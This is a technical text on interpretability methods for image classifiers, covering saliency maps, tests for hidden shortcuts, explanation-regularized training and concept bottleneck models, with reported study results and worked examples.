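The first part of the loss rewards an accurate reconstruction $\hat a$, and the second keeps most entries of $z$ at zero. Each column of $W_d$ is a candidate feature, and a person names it by looking at the images that activate it most. This could reveal a feature nobody thought to look for. But it assumes that the layer combines a few features at a time, and that a name based on the strongest examples also fits the weaker ones. The dictionary's size and the value of $\lambda$ affect which features appear, and anything missing from the reconstruction goes unnamed.

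### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Gender is an obvious thing to check in a classifier of doctors and nurses. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations can reveal a shortcut that the user does not already suspect. They used hand and knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

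They made sure that the networks relied on the added cue by measuring how often it changed the prediction:

$$\text{spurious score}=P(\text{class } j \text{ with the cue}\mid\text{another class without it})$$

Class $j$ is the one that had the cue in training. A network counted as a shortcut model if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every cue and class.

They tested four saliency methods: plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation. They also tested concept activation vectors and influence functions, which rank training images by their effect on a prediction. They did not test Grad-CAM.

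When the test image contained the tag, the shortcut models' saliency maps highlighted it. On the hand X-rays, their structural similarity to an ideal map highlighting only the tag ranged from 0.65 for plain gradients to 0.81 for Guided Backpropagation. But maps from normal models, which ignored the tag, scored between 0.46 and 0.61. On the dog photographs, plain gradients scored higher for the normal model (0.76) than for the shortcut model (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a network uses the tag.

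When the image did not contain the tag, the maps gave no useful warning of the shortcut. For three of the four methods, the maps for hand X-rays from the shortcut and normal models were only weakly similar, so the shortcut had changed them. But a user normally has only one model and so cannot make this comparison, and a map cannot highlight a tag that is absent. No method reliably revealed the blurred background shortcut, even when the image contained the blur.

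Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to judge dog-breed classifiers. They warned one group, but not the other, about possible shortcuts. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
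|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation vectors | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, explanations lowered the rating of the shortcut model from 4 to 3, so people hesitated but did not reject it. They rejected it only when they had both a warning and concept activation vectors, so that they knew which problem to look for and could test for it specifically.

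Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more information about unknown shortcuts than people can see. For each of three cues, they trained 100 shortcut models and 100 normal ones on pictures of simple shapes. They then trained a classifier to tell, from a single explanation, which kind of model had produced it. Given heatmaps from models it had not encountered, the classifier was 79.9% accurate when the cue was a small square, 83.1% when it was a stripe and 71.7% when it was noise, compared with 50% for guessing. It could detect the shortcut even from heatmaps of images that lacked the cue, as long as the images belonged to the affected class.

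This result does not yet help someone with a single suspicious model. Cardozo and colleagues trained each classifier on explanations from 140 models, half of them with the cue that the classifier had to detect. A user who could build such a collection would already know which cue to look for.

### What people learn from the maps

The first evidence that Grad-CAM helps people came from two studies by Selvaraju and colleagues. In one, 43 online workers looked at explanations of photographs that contained two kinds of object, such as a horse and a person, and said which of the two each explanation showed. They were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with Guided Backpropagation. Guessing would be right about half the time, so Guided Grad-CAM helped modestly. Recognizing which object an explanation shows is also much easier than working out how the network behaves.

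In the other study, 54 workers compared explanations from two networks, AlexNet and the more accurate VGG-16, for images that both had classified correctly. The workers rated which network seemed more reliable, on a scale where +2 meant VGG-16 was clearly better. The average rating was +1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and +1.00 with Guided Backpropagation. Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that explanations can help people identify the better model. But the workers may simply have preferred VGG-16's cleaner pictures, especially since Guided Backpropagation did almost as well despite failing the randomization tests on ordinary photographs.

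Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, used a harder test, reasoning that if a map helps people understand a network, they should be able to predict its answers to new images. The researchers recruited 1,150 people online and gave each person one task and one kind of explanation. In each of three sessions, participants studied five images with the network's answers and, in most groups, saliency maps. They then predicted the network's answers for seven new images without maps. One control group studied maps that marked eye-catching parts of the image and were unrelated to the network.

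The first task used a network that distinguished huskies from wolves largely by the background, such as snow or grass. Half of the network's answers that participants studied were wrong, so knowing the animals did not help. In the second task, a network sorted leaves into two plant families that non-experts find hard to tell apart. The third used the kit fox and the red fox, two ImageNet classes that ResNet-50 often confuses.

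The table shows participants' accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who saw no maps, so 1 means no benefit. Statistically significant improvements are in bold.

| Method | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
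| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Maps unrelated to the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM was the most useful method for huskies and wolves. In the last session, people who had studied its maps correctly predicted 84.1% of the network's answers, compared with 62.9% for people who had seen none. No method helped people predict the network's answers for the foxes.

Colin and colleagues attribute the failure to the fact that a saliency map shows only which regions a network uses. A person can learn from a heatmap that the network uses the background. But if it uses the face for both foxes, the person needs to know which property of the face matters, and the map doesn't show that. They measured how alike the highlighted regions of the two classes looked and found that maps helped less when the regions were more alike. This evidence is only suggestive, because there were just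 three tasks and they also differed in other ways. They found no sign that methods with better deletion scores were more useful to people, and if anything those methods were less useful.

The husky result is compatible with Adebayo and colleagues' findings, even though nobody had warned the participants about the background. Every photograph has a background, so every map could show the shortcut. A hospital tag that appears in one image in fifty is much easier to miss.

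### Heatmaps and radiologists

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven saliency methods with radiologists. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of abnormality or device on X-rays that the networks had not trained on, and three others independently marked the same images to show how well people agree. Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121 was generally the best automatic method, but its overlap with the outlines was on average about a quarter lower than the second group's, and its hit rate in the Pointing Game was 29.4% lower.

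The gap was largest for findings that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places. But Grad-CAM's overlap was higher than the radiologists' for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid) and atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue). Accurate classification also did not guarantee accurate maps. The network recognized tubes, wires and other devices very well, with an AUC of 0.969, but the map's hottest point fell on the device only 35.7% of the time.

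Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the maps or the networks were at fault.

*MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2026) used the same X-ray collection to test a network that is interpretable by design. The network cuts an X-ray into 64 squares, scores each one separately and averages the scores. Its map shows those scores, so any square that affects the result also affects the map. The hottest point on the map fell inside the radiologists' outline in 48.5% of cases on average, compared with 37.6% for Grad-CAM on an ordinary network with the same backbone and 81.4% for radiologists.

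Because MedicalPatchNet's map comes directly from the network's calculation, the large remaining gap between the map and radiologists' outlines probably has more to do with which parts of the image the network uses than with errors in the map. Not all of the gap comes from the network using bad evidence. Wienholt and colleagues point out that radiologists outline the whole of an enlarged heart, whereas a network may need only its edges.

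In one X-ray, the networks wrongly diagnosed a pneumothorax, which is air around a collapsed lung. MedicalPatchNet's map and three post-hoc maps of the ordinary network all highlighted a chest tube, the usual treatment for the condition. This is a single case, but it shows that a map can be most informative when it highlights something other than the abnormality.

None of these comparisons shows whether heatmaps improve medical decisions. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, a systematic review from 2026, found 14 suitable studies of breast imaging. Five judged explanations only by whether they looked plausible, and none measured how explanations affected the people reading the scans or their workflow.

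### From a map to a tested hypothesis

Saliency maps are most useful for suggesting what to test. The best starting set is a random sample of images from each class, plus the network's most confident mistakes. Viewing a few hundred maps shows whether a pattern recurs, which matters because a user can find a single striking map to support almost any theory. If the user already suspects a cue, Adebayo and colleagues advise choosing images that contain it and computing the map for the class the network would predict from that cue.

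Two saliency methods may highlight quite different regions. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* warns against picking the map that fits one's intuition, because that would defeat the purpose of checking the model. The difference is a reason to test both regions.

The next step is to turn the region into a testable claim about a property. "Long hair makes the network more likely to answer nurse" can be tested by changing the hair, while "the network looks at the head" is too vague to test. It also helps to list other properties of the same region that could explain the answer, such as make-up or a cap, and to count how often each one occurs with each label in the training data.

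If the cue is easy to edit, the spurious score provides a direct test. Suppose a network labels 200 untagged scans benign, and pasting a hospital tag into the corner changes 150 of those labels to malignant. The score is 150/200 = 0.75. If a plain grey square of the same size changes only 8 labels, the network is responding to the tag and not to just any object in the corner. Painting over the tag in scans that have one tests whether the network also uses the tumour. If it still recognizes most of the malignant tumours, it has learned to use both.

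Some properties, such as a person's gender, are hard to edit convincingly. The user can instead compare accuracy on images that fit the training pattern with accuracy on images that break it, such as female doctors and male nurses. A large gap supports the hypothesis. Retraining on rebalanced data tests it further and may also fix the problem. Because new images alone can improve accuracy, the user should also train a second network on the same number of new images while keeping the original balance.

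A model may rely on a shortcut even if its saliency maps show nothing suspicious. A scanner's contrast or texture affects the whole image, so a model that relies on it may produce a map with no distinct region to investigate. Known shortcuts in medical imaging include the manufacturer of a mammography machine and the use of portable X-ray equipment. Anyone who has records of the hospital, scanner and type of equipment should compare the model's accuracy across these categories, whatever the maps look like.

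## Adding an explanation term to the training loss

Explanation regularization keeps a model's architecture and adds a second term to the training loss:

$$L=L_{\text{class}}+\lambda L_{\text{expl}}$$

$L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual classification loss, which is low when the right class gets a high probability. $L_{\text{expl}}$ is low when the saliency maps have some chosen property, such as leaving out the background. The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly training favors better explanations over lower classification loss. If $\lambda$ is 0, only the classification loss matters. If it is too large, the network may stop classifying. For example, a network that gives every image the same output has zero gradients everywhere, so any penalty for gradients in the wrong place is zero.

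An explanation term doesn't slow down the trained network, but it usually makes training take longer. Most saliency maps are made from gradients, so training requires a second differentiation to compute how the weights affect the map.

### Marking pixels as irrelevant

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, penalized gradients on pixels that people had marked as irrelevant:

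$$L=-\sum_n\sum_k y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk}+\lambda\sum_n\sum_d\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log\hat y_{nk}\right)^2$$

The first term is the classification loss, where $y_{nk}$ is 1 if image $n$ belongs to class $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $\hat y_{nk}$ is the predicted probability. In the second term, $A_{nd}$ is 1 if pixel $d$ of image $n$ is irrelevant and 0 if it is not. If an irrelevant pixel has a gradient of 0.5 and an unmarked one has a gradient of 2, the penalty is $0.5^2=0.25$, because the unmarked pixel does not count. Ross and colleagues chose to shrink irrelevant gradients and not to enlarge relevant ones, because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant gradient should be. (They also added a standard penalty on large weights.)

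They tested the method on handwritten digits with a small grey patch in one corner. The patch's shade depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy in training but only 55% on the test images. When the patches were marked as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the same network reached on digits without patches. This recovery is good evidence that the network stopped relying on the patch. A small gradient alone would not have shown that, because the gradient can also be small when the network relies on the patch but its output is saturated.

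The main drawback is the work of marking images. In a simpler task with two possible rules, Ross and colleagues had to mark about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data, to make a network switch rules. When they put marked images in every training batch, 50 were enough. To avoid marking, they also suggest training a network, treating the pixels with the largest gradients as irrelevant, and training again. Each round gives a network that uses different evidence, and an expert picks the most sensible one. On the patched digits, the second network ignored the patch, although some later ones used it again.

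Boxes are quicker to draw than exact outlines. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023) compared losses that use boxes. A loss that rewarded the share of the map inside the box isolated the object better than one that pushed the map to fill the whole box, and it was less sensitive to badly drawn boxes. On a B-cos network, this loss improved localization with only a minor drop in classification performance. *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (2025) uses a vision-language model to do some of the marking for Ross and colleagues' penalty, and needed 256 training images in a test with artificial patches.

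*Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019) tested several ways of training networks to ignore everything outside an expert's outline. These methods improved accuracy when the test data differed from the training data, but the networks whose saliency maps moved closest to the outlines did not reliably generalize best. One reason may be that the maps themselves are unreliable. In *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) argue that unreliable saliency is a poor signal to optimize. Their loss also rewards stable explanations, and it reduced test errors by 20% compared with the best earlier methods.

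### Making maps consistent

Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency (CGC) needs no marking. Pillai, Koohpayegani and colleagues (2021), in *Consistent Explanations by Contrastive Learning*, started from the idea that if someone flips a photograph, its Grad-CAM map should flip too. For each image $x_i$, their method picks a random transformation $T_i$, which can flip, crop or rescale the image. It then compares the transformed map, $T_i(g(x_i))$, with the map of the transformed image, $g(T_i(x_i))$:

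$$L_i=-\log\frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(T_i(g(x_i)),\,g(T_i(x_i)))/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(T_i(g(x_i)),\,g(T_j(x_j)))/\tau\big)}$$

Here "sim" is cosine similarity, which is 1 for maps that differ only in scale, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss separates similar maps from dissimilar ones. The sum runs over all images in the batch, so the loss is low only if the two maps resemble each other more than they resemble the maps of other images.

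The loss includes the other images to prevent a trivial solution in which every map is uniformly grey and therefore perfectly consistent under flipping. In a batch of two images, a network with such maps has similarities of 1 for both the right and wrong pairs, so its loss is $-\log(1/2)=0.69$. A network with a similarity of 0.9 for the right pair and 0.3 for the wrong one has a loss of 0.26 at $\tau=0.5$. When Pillai and colleagues left out the other images, the maps spread across the whole picture.

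On ImageNet with ResNet-50, CGC raised the share of the Grad-CAM map inside the object's box from 54.77% to 71.75%. Accuracy fell from 76.13% to 74.60%, and training took about 100 hours instead of 70. On four datasets with similar classes, such as bird species and aircraft models, accuracy rose by 0.1 to 2.1 points. Pillai and colleagues think accuracy rose on these datasets because the loss discourages the network from using the same region for every image.

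They also explained the same networks with c-MWP, which CGC had not used in training. The share inside the box rose only from 74.78% to 75.50%. If the network now relied much more on the object, c-MWP should probably have shown a larger change. The c-MWP maps had less room to improve, but a gain of 0.7 points, compared with 17 for Grad-CAM, suggests that CGC mostly changed the Grad-CAM maps.

In *Network Knowledge Prior Guided Learning for Data-Efficient Surface Defect Detection*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoid marking in another way. They train a network to find defects, save its saliency maps, then train a second copy to produce matching maps. They report better accuracy and more concentrated maps. But if the first network relies on a shortcut, its maps may highlight that shortcut, and the second network would then learn to highlight it too.

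### Setting the weight

The usual way to choose a setting such as $\lambda$ is to try several values and keep the one with the best accuracy on held-out validation images. Ross and colleagues warn that if those images contain the same shortcut as the training images, a network that uses the shortcut will score best. They recommend raising $\lambda$ until the two terms of the loss are about the same size. In their experiments this meant a value of about 1,000, and making it ten times larger or smaller made little difference. The right value depends on the scale of the explanation term, so a value chosen for one method may not suit another.

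A larger $\lambda$ doesn't always give better maps. Pillai and colleagues tried six values for CGC with ResNet-18 on ImageNet:

| $\lambda$ | Accuracy | Share of map inside the box |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.76% | 54.47% |
| 0.01 | 66.97% | 56.18% |
| 0.1 | 66.90% | 61.97% |
| 0.5 | 65.14% | 66.19% |
| 1 | 66.37% | 65.83% |
| 2 | 65.89% | 52.60% |

Most of the drop in accuracy came with the smallest weight, which hardly improved the maps. At $\lambda=2$, the maps were worse than with ordinary training. Pillai and colleagues suggest that a large weight applies the loss to maps that are still noisy.

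Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, trained 224 chest X-ray classifiers, varying the disease, the explanation loss and its weight. As the weight rose from 0.25 to 1, median accuracy hardly changed, but mean accuracy fell slightly and the results varied more. The share of the whole map inside the radiologists' boxes rose, but the share of its strongest half inside them fell. This fall is odd because their explanation loss is one minus that share, so more weight should have increased it. One possible reason is that the published formula rounds every cell of the map to 0 or 1. Rounded values don't respond to small changes in the network's weights, so they provide no useful gradient for training.

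It is worth trying several weights for the explanation term and judging them on images where the suspected shortcut no longer predicts the label. If no such images exist, balancing the two loss terms is a reasonable starting point.

### The Spatial Information Bottleneck

Shu (2025), in *Spatial Information Bottleneck for Interpretable Image Classification*, uses only class labels and lets the network's own gradients decide what counts as foreground. The method first computes

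$$R(x)=\nabla_x\,\tfrac12\sum_k p_k(x)^2$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$. The sum of squares measures how concentrated the probabilities are. Half of it is 0.41 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.25 for an even split. $R$ therefore shows which pixels would make the network more or less decided, without picking out one class.

The method turns $R$ into a soft mask by selecting the strongest pixels, blurring the selection and selecting again. It then adds two terms to the loss. The background term penalizes variation in $R$ outside the mask. The foreground term encourages images with similar foregrounds to have similar values of $R$ there.

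Shu trained four kinds of network on five datasets. Accuracy was 0.30 to 2.52 points higher than with ordinary training in all 20 combinations, though some had only one run. Localization on ResNet-50 improved by about one point for Grad-CAM and hardly at all for plain gradients. On the three datasets of birds, pets and dogs, the average insertion score improved for every network, but the average deletion score got worse in 9 of 12 cases. Training took about 2.4 times as long and used twice the memory.

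On the bird dataset, a random mask still gave 3.2 of the 10.7 points that the gradient-based mask added to the insertion score, so some of the benefit doesn't depend on finding the right region. The gradient-based mask can also be far too broad. On the pet photographs it covered 87.3% of the image, and deletion scores got worse for all seven kinds of map tested on ResNet-50.

Shu proves that, under certain conditions, the gradients in a fixed region are enough to recover the network's probabilities nearby. The proof does not show that the region contains the right evidence. If a hospital tag has the largest gradients, it will be in the foreground, and the method may strengthen the network's reliance on it.

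### Adversarial training

Adversarial training makes gradient maps cleaner as a side effect. An adversarial attack makes tiny changes to an image so that a network misclassifies it. Adversarial training finds the most harmful change to each training image, within a limit of $\varepsilon$ per pixel, and trains the network to classify the altered image correctly.

A linear approximation shows why this affects the maps. If the score has gradient $w$, the most harmful change moves every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction that lowers the score, and the total drop is

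$$\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$$

With gradients of 0.3 and −0.1 and a limit of 0.1, the score falls by 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. To resist the attack, the network has to keep the sum of absolute gradients small. Penalties on a sum of absolute values tend to push many of the values to nearly zero and leave a few large ones, so the map becomes sparse. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for networks with one hidden layer, in the limit of many neurons and training images. The paper's experiments with ResNets fit the theory, since gradients became sparser when the attack had a limit per pixel, but not when it had a limit on the total squared change.

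The effect goes beyond sparsity. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) showed that the gradients of adversarially trained networks follow edges and other features that people notice, while those of ordinary networks look like noise. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) showed that the learned features change too. One can roughly reconstruct an image from them and visualize single features directly. But according to *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023), gradients look most meaningful at an intermediate level of robustness, and very robust networks have lower accuracy and less clear gradients.

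Accuracy on ordinary images usually falls. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) reports a drop from 90.9% to 80.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.3% to 70.8% on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The size of the drop depends heavily on the set-up. The paper's perturbation limit for CIFAR-10 was about three times the 8/255 that Lunk and colleagues used to test robustness. Lunk and colleagues found that a small limit made gradients sparser while accuracy stayed close to normal. The ImageNette drop is harder to explain, because the limit there was only 1/255.

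Bhusal and colleagues also showed gradient maps to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. On a scale from 1 to 5, the students' trust in the classification averaged 2.02 with maps from ordinary networks and 3.08 with maps from adversarially trained ones. The clearer maps from the adversarially trained networks increased trust even though those networks were about ten points less accurate on the datasets used.

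The cleaner gradients reflect a real change in how the network responds to pixels. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, found that, conversely, training gradients to look meaningful made networks more robust to attacks. But adversarial training protects only against tiny changes. A metal tag on an X-ray is large and bright, so a network can resist all such changes and still rely on the tag.

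### Better maps of brain tumours

*Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, from October 2026, tested whether CGC's better-placed maps are also more faithful. The data were 3,064 brain MRI slices from 233 patients. Each slice shows one of three kinds of tumour, outlined by radiologists. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 with and without CGC, using $\lambda=0.25$. They divided the patients into five groups and tested on each group in turn, so no patient appeared in both training and test data. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over the five groups.

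| Measure | Ordinary training | CGC |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.63% ± 1.91 | 94.87% ± 1.56 |
| Pointing Game | 27.24% ± 3.76 | 36.02% ± 4.00 |
| Share of map inside the tumour | 11.17% ± 1.60 | 18.01% ± 2.70 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 ± 0.06 | 0.78 ± 0.07 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 ± 0.07 | 0.41 ± 0.07 |
| IROF (higher is better) | 0.57 ± 0.04 | 0.57 ± 0.07 |

Both localization measures improved clearly. Among the faithfulness measures, insertion improved, deletion worsened and IROF stayed the same. For meningiomas, however, deletion improved from 0.69 to 0.41 and insertion worsened from 0.96 to 0.90. The overall differences in insertion and deletion are smaller than the variation between patient groups, so they are weak evidence in either direction. Each score also comes from a different network, so a change may reflect the network's confidence as well as the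 quality of its map.

For pituitary tumours, both networks were over 94% accurate, but the hottest point of the map fell inside the tumour only 7.13% of the time with ordinary training and 12.67% with CGC. Those maps may still be right, since earlier work had shown that one can predict the type of tumour in this dataset from the image outside the tumour, partly because of how the slices were chosen. If the network uses such cues, highlighting the tumour instead would make the map less faithful.

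The study covers one dataset, one architecture, one saliency method and one random seed. It did not measure whether CGC made the maps more consistent under flipping, which the loss rewards. Some random crops kept as little as 8% of the image and may have cut out the tumour. The results don't show that CGC is bad for medical images, but they give no good reason to think it made the explanations more faithful.

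### Telling better evidence from better-looking maps

A small example shows how a map can improve while the evidence stays the same. Suppose the invented tumour classifier ends in global average pooling, and one of its feature maps has an activation of 4 in the cell over the hospital tag. Explanation regularization moves this activation to the cell over the tumour:

$$\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\;\rightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix}$$

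The average is 1 in both cases, so the logit is the same. The cell over the tumour can still respond to the tag because its value depends on a wide area of the image. Grad-CAM now highlights the tumour, but the network depends on the tag as much as before.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) found a similar gap in experiments with a controlled shortcut. Losses that constrained the maps mainly made them more plausible and had smaller and less consistent effects on what the networks relied on. Using the marked regions to create altered training images changed the networks' behaviour more directly, as long as the shortcut and the object could be separated. Someone who has already marked the regions should try altering the images as well as penalizing the maps.

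The most direct test is to compare the regularized network's spurious score (how often adding the shortcut changes the prediction) with an ordinary network's. A drop from 0.75 to 0.10 for a hospital tag would show a real change, but a drop to only 0.72 would mean the regularization has hardly helped, even if the saliency maps look good.

The opposite test removes the right evidence by replacing the tumour with ordinary tissue. If the regularized network has come to rely more on the tumour than the ordinary network does, this should hurt it more. The brain MRI dataset would be suitable because it includes an outline of every tumour. Both networks should get the same edited images. Deletion scores don't allow this comparison, because each network loses the pixels that its own map ranks highest. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* also reports that these scores can get worse even when the other tests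 suggest that a network has switched from the shortcut to the object.

When editing is impractical, an easier check is to explain both networks with a method not used in training, as Pillai and colleagues did with c-MWP. If an improvement appears only in the maps used for training, then training probably changed the maps without changing what the network relies on. Any such test should cover several training runs of each network, because two ordinary networks that differ only in random seed may also rely on a shortcut to different degrees.

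## Training and checking a concept bottleneck model

A concept bottleneck model first scores a list of named concepts, such as "hooked beak" or "bone spur", and then predicts the class from those scores alone. A user can read the scores and correct them. This design is meant to avoid two problems with heatmaps. A heatmap highlights a region without identifying which property of it mattered, and an extra loss term can move the heatmap without changing what the network relies on.

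### From image to concepts to class

The model has two parts. A concept predictor $g$ turns an image $x$ into one score per concept, and a class predictor $f$ turns those scores into a prediction:

$$\hat c=g(x),\qquad \hat y=f(\hat c)$$

The concept predictor is usually an ordinary backbone with one output per concept, and the class predictor is often a single linear layer. Koh and colleagues converted existing networks by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept. The training images need both concept and class labels, but new images don't need any labels.

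Suppose a bird classifier has two concepts, "hooked beak" and "red wing", and computes the logits of two classes like this:

$$S_A=3\times\text{beak}+1\times\text{wing},\qquad S_B=2\times\text{wing}$$

For one photograph, the beak score is 0.2 and the wing score is 0.9. Class A gets 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5 and class B gets 1.8, so the model predicts B. A birdwatcher, who doesn't need to know the species, sees that the beak is clearly hooked and changes its score to 1. Class A now gets 3 + 0.9 = 3.9, class B stays at 1.8, and the prediction changes to A.

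Researchers call such a correction an intervention. They can also use interventions to answer "what if" questions, such as whether the model would still predict severe arthritis if the bone spur score were zero. The answer describes how the model behaves, not what would happen to the patient if a surgeon removed the spur.

### Independent, sequential and joint training

Training uses two losses. The concept loss $L_C$ is low when the concept scores match the concept labels, and the class loss $L_Y$ is low when the predicted class is right. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using them:

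- Independent training fits the concept predictor to the concept labels and, separately, fits the class predictor to the true concept values. The two parts meet only when someone uses the model.
- Sequential training fits the concept predictor first, freezes it, and then fits the class predictor to the scores it produces.
- Joint training fits both parts at once by minimizing a weighted sum of the losses.

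For $k$ concepts, the joint loss for one image is

$$L=L_Y\big(f(g(x)),y\big)+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{k}L_{C}\big(g_j(x),c_j\big)$$

where $c_j$ is the true value of concept $j$ and $y$ is the true class. If $\lambda$ is 0, this is ordinary training and the concept names mean nothing. As $\lambda$ grows, the result approaches sequential training.

An independently trained class predictor learns only from true concept values, so it works well with corrected scores but isn't trained to handle the concept predictor's mistakes. In sequential training, it learns from the predicted scores and can adapt to those mistakes. In joint training, the class loss can also change the concept scores. This usually improves accuracy, but the scores may no longer measure the concepts they are named after.

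### The first results

Koh and colleagues tested the three schemes on 36,369 knee X-rays and on the 11,788 bird photographs in CUB. The X-ray models graded arthritis from 0 to 3 using ten clinical findings, and the bird models identified the species from 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. The table gives errors on test images, so lower is better. The X-ray column shows the root mean square error, a typical distance between the predicted and true grades.

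| Training | X-ray severity | Bird species | Bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

An ordinary network doesn't output concept scores, so the team measured its concept error by fitting linear classifiers to its activations after training. These classifiers made almost three times as many concept errors as the bottleneck models.

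On the X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and a sequential model trained on a quarter of the data did about as well as an ordinary network trained on all of it. On the birds, the jointly trained model was 2.4 percentage points less accurate than an ordinary network, and models trained with the other schemes were 6 to 7 points less accurate.

To simulate a radiologist's corrections, the team replaced predicted findings with the true ones from the dataset. Correcting two of the ten findings cut the X-ray error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent model did best, as expected from its training. Corrections also helped the bird models, but a large improvement required correcting several groups of attributes. Koh and colleagues call the bird results optimistic because they assumed that experts never make mistakes and that all birds of a species share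 the same attributes.

The bottleneck also gave some protection against using the background as a shortcut for identifying the bird. The team pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, so that each species always appeared in one kind of place during training and a different kind during testing. The ordinary network got 62.7% of the test images wrong, while the bottleneck models still got 48% to 50% wrong. An attribute such as a black wing belongs to many species, so it appeared on many backgrounds and was harder to predict from the background alone.

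When the team trained a joint X-ray model with $\lambda=0.01$ instead of 1, replacing its concept scores with the true values made its predictions slightly worse.

### Leakage

Leakage occurs when a concept score carries information about the class beyond whether the concept is present. For example, a jointly trained model could score "black wing" at 0.95 for crows and 0.75 for grackles. Both scores correctly indicate a black wing, but the class predictor can use the difference to tell the species apart. If a user confirms a grackle's black wing by setting the score to 1, the model may change its answer to crow.

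In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained X-ray models with only one of the ten findings to show how much information can leak. No single finding determines the severity of arthritis, so these models should have done badly. Classifiers given the finding's true value had errors of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the finding, and independent models did about as well. But the joint models had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 they reached with all ten findings. Their score for the one finding evidently also carried other information about severity.

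Margeloiu and colleagues also computed saliency maps for individual bird concepts. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the leg, even in independent models. This is weaker evidence than the one-concept test, because the maps came from Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and plain gradients, which may be unfaithful to the model.

Later researchers measured leakage with mutual information, $I(a;b)$, which is how much knowing $a$ reduces the uncertainty about $b$. The version that Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026) use in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* is

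$$\text{leakage}=\frac{I(\text{score};\text{class})-I(\text{true concept};\text{class})}{H(\text{class})}$$

where $H(\text{class})$ is the total uncertainty about the class, and a negative result counts as zero. If the true concept removes 10% of that uncertainty and the predicted score removes 25%, the leakage is 0.15. Moreau and colleagues found that the concepts their models detected worst also leaked the most. They added a differentiable version of the measure to the training loss, which greatly reduced leakage.

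However, low leakage does not always indicate a better model. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a leakage of 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck model and 0.002 for an energy-based variant. The variant's leakage was so low because it predicted the class from the image rather than from its concepts.

### Concepts from language models and CLIP

Labelling 112 attributes for thousands of photographs takes a lot of work, and most datasets have no concept labels. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) replaced the human labellers with two existing models, GPT-3 and CLIP.

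They asked GPT-3 to list each class's most important features, the things that usually appear around it and the broader categories it belongs to. They then deleted long phrases, near-duplicates and concepts that CLIP rarely detected in the training images. They also deleted concepts too similar to a class name, because a high score for the concept "lemon" would not explain why the model predicted the class "lemon".

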